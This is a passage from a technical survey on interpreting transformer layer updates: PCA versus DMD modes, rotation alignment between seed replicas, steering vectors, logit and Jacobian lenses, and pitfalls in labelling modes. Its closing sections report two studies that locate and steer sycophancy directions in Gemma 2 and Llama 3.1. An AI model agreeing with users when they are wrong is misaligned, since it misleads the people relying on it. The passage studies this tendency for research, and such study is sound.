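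To compare principal components with DMD modes, they reduced a state in GPT-2 Small to between 8 and 64 directions and used only those to predict the state one to nine layers later. On their scale, the best possible choice of directions scores 0 and a random choice scores 1. Principal components scored 0.48 lower (better) than DMD modes when predicting the next layer, but only 0.12 lower when predicting nine layers later. The gap shrank with prediction distance from every starting layer, so it doesn't shrink only because the longest predictions have to start early in the network.

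Principal components are the best directions for reconstructing the current state, which helps most when predicting the next state, because the two are still very similar. Their advantage over DMD modes shrinks as the target layer gets further away. This fits the idea that the directions with the most variance differ from those that the layer-to-layer map carries forward, but the DMD modes did not overtake the principal components at any distance. The principal components also had the larger effect in an ablation test. For now, the reason to use DMD modes is their eigenvalues, since they have not given better predictions.

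### One map for all layers or one for each

Each layer has its own weights, so a single map for all layers describes an average. Suppose one layer doubles its input and the next halves it, so a state of 1 becomes 2 and then 1 again. The best single multiplier is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.8. Repeatedly multiplying by 0.8 would produce steady decay, but neither layer multiplies its input by 0.8, and the two layers together leave the state unchanged. The longest vectors also influence the fit most, as in a pooled PCA.

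Dhor and Chen compared the error of a pooled map with that of separate maps on layer steps they hadn't used for fitting. Pooling increased the error by 65 per cent for GPT-2 Small, 28 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 19 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base. They report these differences as penalties of 39, 22 and 16 per cent, which are shares of the pooled error. The eigenvalues of neighbouring layers also differed 3 to 12 times as much as those from two halves of the text at one layer.

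This is a serious problem for interpreting the eigenvalues in Kayal and Dashti's study, which fits a single map per subject across all layer steps. They used Qwen2.5-3B, which isn't among the three models Dhor and Chen tested, so the penalty may be smaller or larger there. The very different fits at the first, middle and last steps suggest that at least the ends of the network need separate maps. Kayal and Dashti propose fitting separate maps to blocks of layers in future work.

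Kim and colleagues fit a map to each layer separately and read each eigenvalue as a tendency of that layer alone. In networks at the start of training, the share of eigenvalues with a magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05 predicted which training runs would later become unstable. When a run that failed was compared with one that didn't, the failed run had the higher share 99.5 per cent of the time. Eigenvalues can therefore carry useful information about a network even when nobody has interpreted their modes.

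## How can modes be matched between models trained from different seeds?

Two analyses of the same kind of model can return different modes because they used different text, started the decomposition from different random values, or examined models from different training runs. All three can affect a comparison of two models, so it helps to measure the effects of the first two within a single model.

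Changing the text alone can have a large effect, as Dhor and Chen found when their selections of DMD modes had an agreement of only 0.29. Rerunning the decomposition hardly affects ordinary PCA, but it does affect methods with a random start. When Dhor and Chen trained sparse autoencoders from different seeds on the same GPT-2 states, the best matches between the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.526. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, cite similar figures, 0.48 and 0.51, for a method that splits a model's weights into simple parts. Their own version looks only for the parts that process chosen inputs, and its results agreed better across two seeds when they applied it to two short lines of Python.

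These figures limit what a comparison of models can show. If the modes from two halves of the text have an overlap of 0.75 within one model, an overlap of 0.7 between two models is hardly evidence that retraining changed anything.

### Why a new training run changes the coordinates

Models trained from different seeds start from different random weights, so coordinate 7 of one model has no particular relation to coordinate 7 of another. In many architectures, we can even rotate a trained model's residual stream without changing its output.

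Suppose the model uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. We first fold the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector, because unequal gains would stretch particular axes. Each block then reads Wh/‖h‖, apart from a constant. If Q is a rotation, we replace every h with Qh and every reading matrix W with WQᵀ:

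WQᵀ(Qh)/‖Qh‖ = Wh/‖h‖

The two sides are equal because QᵀQ = I and a rotation preserves length. We also multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes into the stream by Q, so everything the model adds to the stream rotates too. The output matrix reads from the stream, so it changes in the same way as W. The rotated model then gives every next token the same probability as before.

If a rotation Q is applied to the representation space, each layer update D becomes QD and each mode v becomes Qv. The scores and explained variance stay the same, since (Qv)ᵀ(QD) = vᵀD. Two models that differ only by a rotation would therefore have modes with identical scores, but those modes could point in completely different directions.

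LayerNorm, which many older models use, restricts this freedom slightly because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Subtracting the mean turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if we first rotate (1, 1) by 45 degrees to (0, 1.41), the result is (−0.71, 0.71). Only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, or reverse it, leave such a model's function unchanged. We can remove the restriction by subtracting the mean from everything the embeddings and blocks write to the stream. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm.

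The optimiser breaks the symmetry in a different way. Adam, which was used to train most language models, divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's own recent size. On the first step, it turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is (1, 0), whereas rotating the original step would give (1.4, −0.2). Plain gradient descent takes equivalent steps in both coordinate systems.

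Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights in each attention head. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights were 56 per cent apart. This experiment only tested rotations inside attention heads. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) rotated a transformer's parameters much more widely, and Adam then trained it less well. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2023 that some axes of the residual stream stand out, and they traced most of this to Adam.

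Singh also shows that Muon, a newer optimiser, treats rotated versions alike. But people often use such optimisers only for the hidden layers, as *ARO* (2026) notes, so a model trained with Muon may still have special axes.

We still need a way to match axes between models trained from different seeds, even if Adam's bias leads each model to concentrate something on single axes. Reordering the axes doesn't change how Adam works, so the random starting weights determine which axes each model uses.

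### Matching by scores

The simplest method is to run both models on the same tokens, decompose each model's updates separately, and correlate the scores. This doesn't require comparing the models' coordinates. Suppose a mode in model A scores 3, −1, −4 and 2 on four updates, and a mode in model B scores −6, 2, 8 and −4 on the same tokens and layers. The correlation is −1, so their scores follow the same pattern with opposite signs. Model B's scores are twice as large in magnitude, which is a real difference between the models because a rotation can't change the size of a score.

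With several modes, we get a table of absolute correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which here matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Matching each mode separately to its highest-scoring partner would assign B1 to both A1 and A2.

A mode may also correlate at 0.7 with each of two modes in the other model. Principal-component scores within one model are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations add, and the two modes together explain 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 of the variance in the first mode's scores. The axes within their plane are rotated, so matching planes is better than matching single modes in this case.

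Scores can also correlate for uninteresting reasons. If updates grow with depth in both models, scores pooled over layers will correlate even when the models treat individual tokens quite differently. It is therefore important to subtract each layer's mean in both models and leave out the very long vectors at the first token. Pairing each document in model A with a different document in model B then shows how much correlation to expect by chance.

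Matching by scores can only pair modes that both decompositions returned. We need a map between the two models' coordinates to transfer other directions, such as one used for steering.

### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best carries one set of vectors onto another. Let the rows of X be the centred updates of model A and the rows of Y the centred updates of model B for the same tokens and layers. We want the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

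‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, and a singular value decomposition of the cross-product matrix gives the solution:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

For example, let model A have the updates (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and model B the updates (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). Then

XᵀY = [0 8; −2 0] and R = [0 1; −1 0]

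This R rotates every update of model A by 90 degrees and reproduces model B's updates exactly. In general, R may include a reflection, which is fine because the symmetry of the residual stream includes reflections. We can add up XᵀY batch by batch, as with the running covariance.

Since updates are rows here, a mode v of model A becomes Rᵀv in model B. We can then pair the mapped modes with model B's modes by absolute cosine similarity, again using the Hungarian algorithm, or compare whole subspaces by their principal angles.

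A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, so it can fit data that have nothing in common. If X and Y each contain n unrelated vectors of independent random numbers in d dimensions, and n is no larger than d, the best rotation explains a share of about

1 − n/(2d)

of the variance in Y. For d = 4,096, this is 88 per cent with 1,000 tokens and still 50 per cent with 4,096. On new tokens, the same rotation would predict worse than simply using the mean. We therefore have to fit R on one set of documents and test it on others.

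### Why one rotation has to serve neighbouring layers

The exact symmetry uses the same rotation at every layer, because the residual stream carries vectors from one layer to the next unchanged. One could instead fit a separate rotation to the states at each layer. Suppose this gives h_B(l) = h_A(l)R(l) at layer l and h_B(l+1) = h_A(l+1)R(l+1) at the next. The updates of model B are then

D_B(l) = D_A(l)R(l+1) + h_A(l)[R(l+1) − R(l)]

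The first term is the rotated update. The second comes from the difference between the two rotations, and it can be large because this difference multiplies the whole state. If the state has length 10 and the two rotations turn it to directions 6 degrees apart, the second term has a length of about 1.05, which is more than the length of an update of length 1. Even small errors in two separately fitted rotations could therefore create apparent modes of change that are really modes of the states.

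With a single R, the second term disappears. One can fit R by summing XᵀY over the updates of all layers, after rescaling them so that the late layers don't dominate. A stricter test is to fit R on the updates of some layers and apply it to those of others. If R fits the other layers poorly, the models may have similar modes at each layer without being rotated copies of each other.

### How well do rotations align seed replicas?

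McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested rotations on states, not updates. The smaller of the study's two models is a toy transformer with two layers, 64 dimensions and about 104,000 parameters. It takes sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs the current bracket, its nesting depth, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann trained five versions independently and another five that shared frozen input and output weights. The larger model is Pythia-70m, which has six layers, 512 dimensions and nine publicly available seeds, each trained independently.

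McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the states of one seed and used it to reconstruct the states of the others, both before and after a Procrustes rotation. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a negative value means the autoencoder did worse than predicting the mean.

| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
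| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of R from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

The improvement is large, and overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason if the fits used anywhere near the 65,536 Pythia tokens that McCann collected, although McCann doesn't report a test on held-out documents. But reconstruction is a weak test of whether two models share features. McCann also gave the toy model's autoencoders Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real states, and they reconstructed 94 to 98 per cent of its variance. A rotation that only aligns the covariances of two models could therefore produce most of the recovery. That would still support matching principal components, which depend only on the covariance, but not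 matching the autoencoder's individual directions.

McCann also compared individual directions by measuring how strongly each direction of the first seed's autoencoder responded to every token in two Pythia seeds, then correlating the responses. The average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. In the toy models with shared weights, it rose to 0.27–0.74. So rotation recovers part of the correspondence between features, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

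The toy models' weights didn't match either. If the models were exact rotated copies, their weights would match after alignment, apart from other known symmetries such as reordering the attention heads. In the models with shared input and output weights, the largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30 after McCann's best alignment, well above the threshold of 0.001 set in advance. McCann suggests that different weights can produce the same activations, so the models' activations may be rotated copies even though their weights are not.

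### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann concludes that the rotations between Pythia seeds are uniform random draws from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is the distance from the identity in the table. It follows from

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the trace is close to zero and the distance is close to √1,024 = 32. A comparison of R's eigenvalues with those of simulated random rotations found no difference in any of 56 fits, with p-values of about 1.

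Neither test is very demanding. For example, a non-random matrix that moves each coordinate to the next position and the last one to the first is exactly 32 from the identity. Its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, and those of a random rotation are nearly so. The p-values are also hard to interpret, because the test assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of one rotation are not independent. The 56 fits are not independent either, since they come from eight pairs of models at seven points in the network.

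McCann searched separately for reorderings. The nearest was at a distance of 29.6, about as far as a random matrix is from its best-matching reordering. Adding sign flips would not explain this distance, because a random reordering with half its signs flipped would lie within about 22.6 of one with no flips. The fitted rotations are therefore not just the relabelling of axes that remains possible under Adam.

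The data may also leave much of R undetermined, which is the more serious difficulty. Procrustes alignment always returns a complete rotation, even if the states vary in only a few directions, and the rest of R is then arbitrary. One of McCann's results shows this. Between two checkpoints of the same toy training run, the rotation at the input had a distance of 10.4 from the identity, almost as far as a random one. Yet the autoencoder explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation. The input states combine nine meaningful tokens with six position coordinates, so they span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. If R were the identity in those 15 and random in the other 49, its distance would be √98, or 9.9. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that the directions a model uses have turned. Restricting R to the leading modes and testing only that part would be more informative.

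Pythia-70m gives a more useful comparison between checkpoints. From step 3,000 to step 143,000 of one run, the distance at layer 3 was 16.8, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72 in R. Most coordinates therefore kept much of their meaning, whereas the average entry between seeds is near zero. This is consistent with the random starting weights largely fixing the coordinates early in training. However, this is only one pair of checkpoints, and the autoencoder's explained variance after rotation was 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on.

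### Why did the unrotated dictionaries match so well?

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and compared their directions without rotating either set. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. This would be very surprising if the two models used randomly rotated coordinates, because the best match for an unrelated direction among 4,096 in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.16.

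It is also higher than the 0.526 that Dhor and Chen found for two autoencoders trained on the same model. Their autoencoders had a different design and were trained on a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if changing the language model made two dictionaries more alike.

McCann takes the high similarity as a sign that the dictionaries align while the encoders, which take the activations as input, don't. A simpler explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same random values and their directions moved little during training. If two identical directions each turn 16 degrees in unrelated ways, their cosine is still about 0.92. The training set of 65,536 tokens is small for an autoencoder, which makes this explanation more plausible. McCann doesn't describe the starting values, so it is unconfirmed. Comparing each direction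 with its starting value, or repeating the training with a different autoencoder seed for each model, would settle the question. The transfer results in the table don't depend on the answer, because they use a single autoencoder for all seeds.

### Does one rotation fit all layers?

McCann fitted a new rotation at each point in the network. The reconstruction scores after rotation were similar throughout the toy model, which McCann takes as a sign that the rotation isn't specific to one layer. But similar scores only show that some rotation works at each point, not that the same rotation works at all of them.

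The toy models with shared weights have identical input vectors and output weights, so a common rotation would have to preserve the directions of those vectors and the directions the output weights read, and turn only the others. Testing for such a rotation would take little computing, since it only requires applying the R from one layer to the states of another. Until someone does this, McCann's results don't show whether the layer updates of two seeds align.

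### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built three in one toy model by subtracting the average activations for one kind of input from those for another, then added them unchanged to other models that shared its input and output weights. The vector for nesting depth worked almost equally well in those models (effect ratio 1.02). The vector for suppressing the report of an invalid sequence had to be about four times as strong. The vector for closing brackets disturbed the other models 8.4 times as much as the original. This fits the idea that the shared, frozen weights fix some directions while training can rotate others.

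In Pythia-70m, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed the output of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as the output of the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured it with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which records only how much the output probabilities change. It can't show that a vector for positive sentiment made the text negative. An unrelated vector of the same length might well change the output as much, so testing one would be a useful control.

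The abstract also states that a rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but McCann applied the vectors only without rotation. The experiments show that copying a direction from one seed to another is unreliable, but they don't test whether rotating it first solves the problem.

### A baseline made from seed replicas

Even after a good alignment, we need to know how similar two models must be before we call their modes the same. Dhor and Chen's test of Pythia-160M shows how easily this judgment can go wrong. They compared models by the eigenvalues of their fitted layer maps, and counted two models as distinct if they differed by more than two halves of the text did within one model.

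Dhor and Chen's test classified all 36 comparisons between model families as distinct. It also classified as distinct all nine comparisons between seed replicas of Pythia-160M, which shared their architecture, data and data order. The closest replicas differed by 4.64 times the threshold. Because the test separates even retrained copies of the same model, it can't show whether two models have something in common. Dhor and Chen explain that their threshold covers only the error from sampling text. The functions of the state used in the fit also differ between models, and more text doesn't remove that difference.

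The replicas tended to be closer to each other than to other families. When a replica comparison and a between-family comparison were each chosen at random, the replicas had the smaller distance 75 per cent of the time on the original measure and 84 per cent on a more robust one. In the middle of the network, the best figure was 97 per cent, but it probably rests on only three pairs of models because, judging by the counts, the nine replica comparisons appear to be three pairs at three depths.

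Dhor and Chen therefore recommend a baseline calibrated on seed replicas. For modes of layer updates, it could work as follows:

1. Decompose the updates of several replicas with the same text and settings.
2. Match the modes of every pair of replicas and record the score correlations or principal angles.
3. Match the model of interest to each replica in the same way.
4. Check whether its matches are worse than those among the replicas.

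Suppose the leading modes of replicas trained from different seeds typically correlate at 0.65, and those of a fine-tuned model correlate with theirs at 0.6. The fine-tuned model then differs from the replicas only slightly more than they differ from each other. Without the replicas, we might have taken 0.6 as a sign that fine-tuning had changed the modes considerably. We also need to know the correlation expected by chance, to tell whether the modes match at all.

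The number of replicas limits how small a p-value can be, just as the number of untrained control networks does. With nine replicas, the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Comparing all 36 pairs of replicas doesn't lower this limit, because the pairs aren't independent: each replica appears in eight of them.

Training that many replicas is practical only for small models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead generate variants of an existing model by altering components that don't matter for a given task. To compare two models, they test whether a model's representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. If neither is consistently closer, they treat the two models as working in the same way. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the average equivalence score, from 0 to 1, was 0.73 within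 the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families.

Such variants are probably too strict a baseline for modes. They keep the original model's coordinates and most of its weights, so they are likely to differ from it less than a retrained copy does.

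## How is a mode given a meaning?

A decomposition returns a mode as a list of numbers, which an analyst has to interpret. The analyst usually starts with the text on which the mode scores highest and lowest, and then checks which parts of the model write along the mode's direction, which output words it makes more likely, and which known properties its scores correlate with. Any of these may suggest a name for the mode, which then needs testing.

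### Reading the extreme examples

Each score of an update mode belongs to one token at one layer. The analyst sorts the scores and prints perhaps twenty from each end, each with its layer, its position and the preceding thirty words. The list should include at most one example per document so that a single repeated phrase can't fill it. Making a separate list for each layer keeps the large updates of late layers from displacing those of early layers.

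The tokens with the most extreme scores usually fit several descriptions. If the twenty highest scores all fall on "However" at the start of a sentence, the mode might respond to words of contrast, capital letters or tokens after a full stop. A random sample of tokens with middling scores narrows this down. If it contains many other sentence openings, such as "The" and "She", the last two descriptions are wrong. Replacing "However" with "But" would then show whether the mode responds to contrast or only to the word "However".

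Centring subtracts the mean update, so a token with a score of zero moved along the mode as far as the average token did. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that the layer did not change the token.

### Which heads and MLPs write the mode

A layer update is the sum of what the attention heads and the MLP block add, so its score splits in the same way. Let o₁ to o_H be the outputs of the heads, m the MLP output and D̄ the mean update. Then

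score = vᵀo₁ + … + vᵀo_H + vᵀm − vᵀD̄

The attention block may also add a bias, a constant vector that belongs to no particular head. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) divides it equally among the heads. This choice makes no difference after centring, because the bias is the same for every token.

Take a layer with two heads and an MLP block, and the mode v = (0.8, 0.6):

| | Output for one token | Projection on v | Average projection over all tokens | Difference |
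|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (5, 0) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Head B | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| MLP | (0, −5) | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Whole layer | (4, −2) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The token's score is 1.5, and nearly all of it comes from head B. Head A has the largest projection, so without the averages we would have credited it instead. But head A writes almost the same amount for every token, and the MLP block cancels most of that amount.

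To see which component drives the mode in general, we can compute its share of the variance of the scores:

share = Cov(component's projection, score) / Var(score)

The shares add up to 1, and a component that usually works against the others has a negative share. We can also trace a head's projection back to the tokens it attended to, because the head's output is a weighted sum over them. If most of head B's 1.3 comes from a name twelve words earlier, the mode may carry information about that name. In models such as Gemma 2, which normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, we need to rescale each head's output in the same way before projecting it.

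The contributions in this attribution add up exactly, but they aren't causal effects, because the MLP output itself depends on what the heads write. We also can't assume that a mode shares the known function of the head that writes it. Ahmad and colleagues applied an SVD to the weights of individual heads and MLP blocks. They found that heads known for copying names to the output perform several overlapping functions along different directions, some of them hard to interpret, so a mode written by such a head need not concern names.

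### The logit lens

The output matrix W holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by a mode v gives one number per token, which shows how strongly the mode favours that token. The tokens with the highest values describe the positive end of the mode, and those with the lowest describe the negative end, since W(−v) = −Wv. If the final normalisation has learned gains, we first multiply them into W.

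Every direction, even a meaningless one, produces a list of top tokens. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if the values for a random direction were independent and normally distributed, the highest would still lie more than four standard deviations above the average. It is therefore worth also printing the lists for a few random directions and asking someone to label all the lists without knowing which ones are random.

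The logit lens needs no training. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that it therefore avoids a worry about trained probes, which may learn a property themselves instead of finding it in the model. However, the lens measures alignment with a single fixed projection, so it can miss a concept that the model represents in some other way.

This happens most often in early layers. Later layers may rewrite a direction before it reaches the output matrix, a problem that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* calls "representational drift". Some directions may serve only as input to later layers, for example by marking the subject of a sentence, and never favour particular output words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the lens's top predictions in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The paper's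 likely explanation is that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a poor reading usually produces one of them.

### Trained lenses and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens tries to correct the drift. For each layer it learns a matrix A and a vector b that turn the state h into

(I + A)h + b

before the usual normalisation and output matrix. Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Moving the state by s along a mode changes the corrected state by s(I + A)v, so we can read a mode from W(I + A)v and ignore b.

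*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model. After the first layer, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first in 3.0 per cent of cases and the tuned lens in 9.0 per cent. After the eighth, the figures were 17.0 and 24.6 per cent, and after the last, both were 39.0 per cent. Even the tuned lens recovers little from the first layers, perhaps partly because the model hasn't yet computed much about the next token at that depth.

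A trained lens can also make readings worse. *LatentLens* (2026) trained one on the image tokens of a model that combines the language model OLMo with the image encoder CLIP. The lens made early layers easier to interpret, but in layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable tokens fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, even though the training penalised large departures from the plain logit lens.

A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change to the state does to later output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026. For each layer l, it averages the Jacobian from that layer's state to the final state:

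J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens can therefore detect words the model is disposed to produce later in the text, as well as the next token. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect, the lens's readings included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

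To read an update mode this way, we would rank the tokens by W J v, using the J for the point just after the layer. A mode found by pooling layers has a separate reading at each layer. If these readings differ, one name may not fit the mode at every layer.

The paper reports that the Jacobian lens gives noisy, largely uninterpretable readings in roughly the first third of the model. The basic method also covers only single-token concepts. Averaging can hide an effect that depends on context. For example, a direction that raises "yes" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest would appear to have no effect on "yes".

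### Known variables and sparse autoencoder features

Many modes may reflect simple properties of a token, such as its position, its frequency in ordinary text or its part of speech. We can test this by fitting a regression that predicts a mode's scores from these properties on some documents, then evaluating it on others. The regression should also include the layer, because updates grow with depth and this can otherwise obscure the effects of the other variables.

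Related variables make the result harder to interpret. For example, frequency alone might explain 40 per cent of the variance in the scores, part of speech alone 45 per cent, and both together 48 per cent. The two variables would then share 37 of those percentage points, since words like "the" and "of" are both frequent and grammatical. Rare grammatical words, such as "albeit", and frequent nouns, such as "time", are the most useful test cases because the two explanations predict different scores for them.

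If someone has already trained and labelled a sparse autoencoder for the model, we can also look for features that resemble the mode. The simplest measure is the cosine between the mode and a feature's direction. With 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would have an absolute cosine of about 0.07, so a cosine of 0.5 is well above chance. But a mode that is an equal sum of four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, and the label of any one would be misleading.

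Most autoencoders are trained on states, so another useful check is whether a feature's activation changes across the layer when the mode's score is high. This requires one autoencoder that covers the states before and after the layer. The labels also need some caution, because Heap and colleagues obtained similar labelling scores for trained and random networks.

### Testing a description

A good description should allow someone to predict the mode's scores on new text. The test has five steps:

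1. Write the description using one set of documents.
2. Choose tokens from other documents, mostly at random, with some extra ones from both ends.
3. Give a person or a language model the description and the text, but not the scores, and ask for a predicted score for each token.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real scores, separately for each layer.
5. Repeat the test after shuffling the descriptions, so that each mode has the description of another.

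The shuffled test matters because a rater can guess some scores without a useful description, for example by predicting unusual values for punctuation. If the correct description gives a correlation of 0.55 and shuffled ones give 0.35 on average, most of the correlation doesn't depend on having the correct description.

The choice of test tokens also affects how accurate a description appears. Suppose a mode scores high on the 1 per cent of tokens that are full stops at the end of a paragraph, but is described as "punctuation", which fits 10 per cent of all tokens. In a test with 50 high-scoring tokens and 50 random ones, the description would be right about all of the first group and around 45 of the second, giving an accuracy of about 95 per cent. In ordinary text, however, only one punctuation mark in ten would score high, so the description is too broad. This problem is visible in random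 samples but not in a test made up mostly of extreme scores.

### Common labelling errors

A common error is to name a mode after only one of its ends. If the positive end contains questions and the negative end contains computer code, calling it the "question mode" makes a very low score seem to mean "certainly not a question" when it means "code". The two ends may also have no meaningful connection. On a true scale, such as one from informal to formal language, tokens in the middle should have intermediate properties, which is another reason to examine the middle of the range.

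Another error is to read a mixture as a single concept. PCA readily produces mixtures because its components must be perpendicular. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested how well different methods isolate information that earlier research had located in GPT-2 Small's states. They divided the residual stream into subspaces and replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another input, which differed in a single respect, such as the previous token. They measured how concentrated the effect was in one subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subspaces built from principal components averaged 0.38 or 0.32, depending on the order of the components. Random subspaces averaged 0.21, and those from Huang and Hahn's own method averaged 0.71. The principal components therefore tended to spread one piece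 of information over several subspaces, so a label for one subspace may describe only part of that information.

Analysts also often choose a label after seeing the examples. With ten modes and fifty possible concepts, about 25 of the 500 pairs would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. Writing down the candidate concepts in advance and correcting for the number of tests reduces the risk of labelling a mode by a chance match.

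### Three kinds of sycophancy

Two 2026 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, show how hard it is to name components in practice. Both decompose contrasts between prompts, not layer updates.

Jain and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B, a model with 42 layers, 948 short situations in which someone puts pressure on the speaker to agree. Each situation appeared with four different instructions. Three described a person who agrees, each for a different reason: warmth, winning approval, or avoiding conflict. The fourth, neutral instruction described a balanced, honest person. The paper calls the three behaviours "modes", but they are not directions. For each situation, they subtracted the last token's state under the neutral instruction from its state under each of the others. Without this subtraction, the states mostly reflect the situation, and those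 for two different personas have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

They then used PCA to find 50 directions for each behaviour and compared the resulting subspaces by their principal angles. At layer 18, the results were:

| Behaviours compared | Directions with a cosine above 0.9, out of 50 | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and conflict avoidance | 17 | 0.77 |
| Warmth and approval | 13 | 0.75 |
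| Approval and conflict avoidance | 8 | 0.68 |

The best-aligned directions accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in the differences. Jain and colleagues interpret them as a shared sycophancy axis, with the three behaviours diverging in later directions that account for less variance.

The amount of overlap is more convincing evidence for this than the order, because the best match between two random 50-dimensional subspaces in this model would have a cosine of only about 0.23. The order alone is weak evidence, since principal angles always run from the closest match to the most distant.

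It is less clear that the shared directions represent sycophancy. All three sets of differences subtract the same neutral states, so any direction in which those states vary strongly can appear in all three. The neutral instruction is two sentences long, while the others have four or five, so some of the common shift may come from the longer description of a person. Jain and colleagues also wrote a long instruction for a person who never agrees just to please, but they used it only to compare the model's replies, and their activation data covers only the other four instructions. If subtracting the neutral states from the states under this instruction gave the same leading directions, "sycophancy" would be the wrong label for them.

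A simple classifier separated the activations for the four instructions perfectly from layer 14 onwards, which is not very surprising, since the instructions contain different words. In a further test without personas, where only the situations encouraged one behaviour or another, accuracy was still 96.7 per cent. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have relied on the wording of the situations in this test.

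They also used the logit lens to track, across layers, how far each behaviour's next-token prediction differed from the neutral one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stayed below 0.06 up to layer 22, rose to between 12.9 and 18.6 at layer 33, and fell back to between 0.05 and 0.11 by layer 40. They conclude that the model represents the behaviour early and settles on an output only later. But the low divergence in the middle layers may only mean that the lens doesn't work well there. The peak is also hard to interpret as the model settling on different outputs, because the predictions are almost the same again near the end of the network.

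### Ten components read through the logit lens

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, decomposed a different contrast. They wrote two prompts for each of 200 multiple-choice questions. In both, the user suggests an answer that differs from the one the model gives when nobody states an opinion. Option A is the user's suggestion in the first prompt and the model's own answer in the second. Both prompts end with "Answer: (A)", so their final tokens are identical. For each of three models, Chen and colleagues took the state just before the closing bracket in both prompts, subtracted the second from the first, centred the differences and applied PCA.

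Chen and colleagues then use the logit lens to read both ends of the ten leading components. They report that the positive ends consistently favour analytical words, such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The negative ends mix words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", with rare code tokens, such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", that have no clear link to sycophancy. They conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as a sycophancy signal.

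Their own examples for each model fit the labels less well:

| Model and layer | Positive ends | Negative ends |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 of 42 | "legitimate", "arguably", "sunny", "breezy" | "MockMvc", "AppModule", "discouraging", "toxicity" |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 of 32 | "reasoning", "rationale", "explicitly", "all" | ".DropDown", ".Currency", "only", "alone" |
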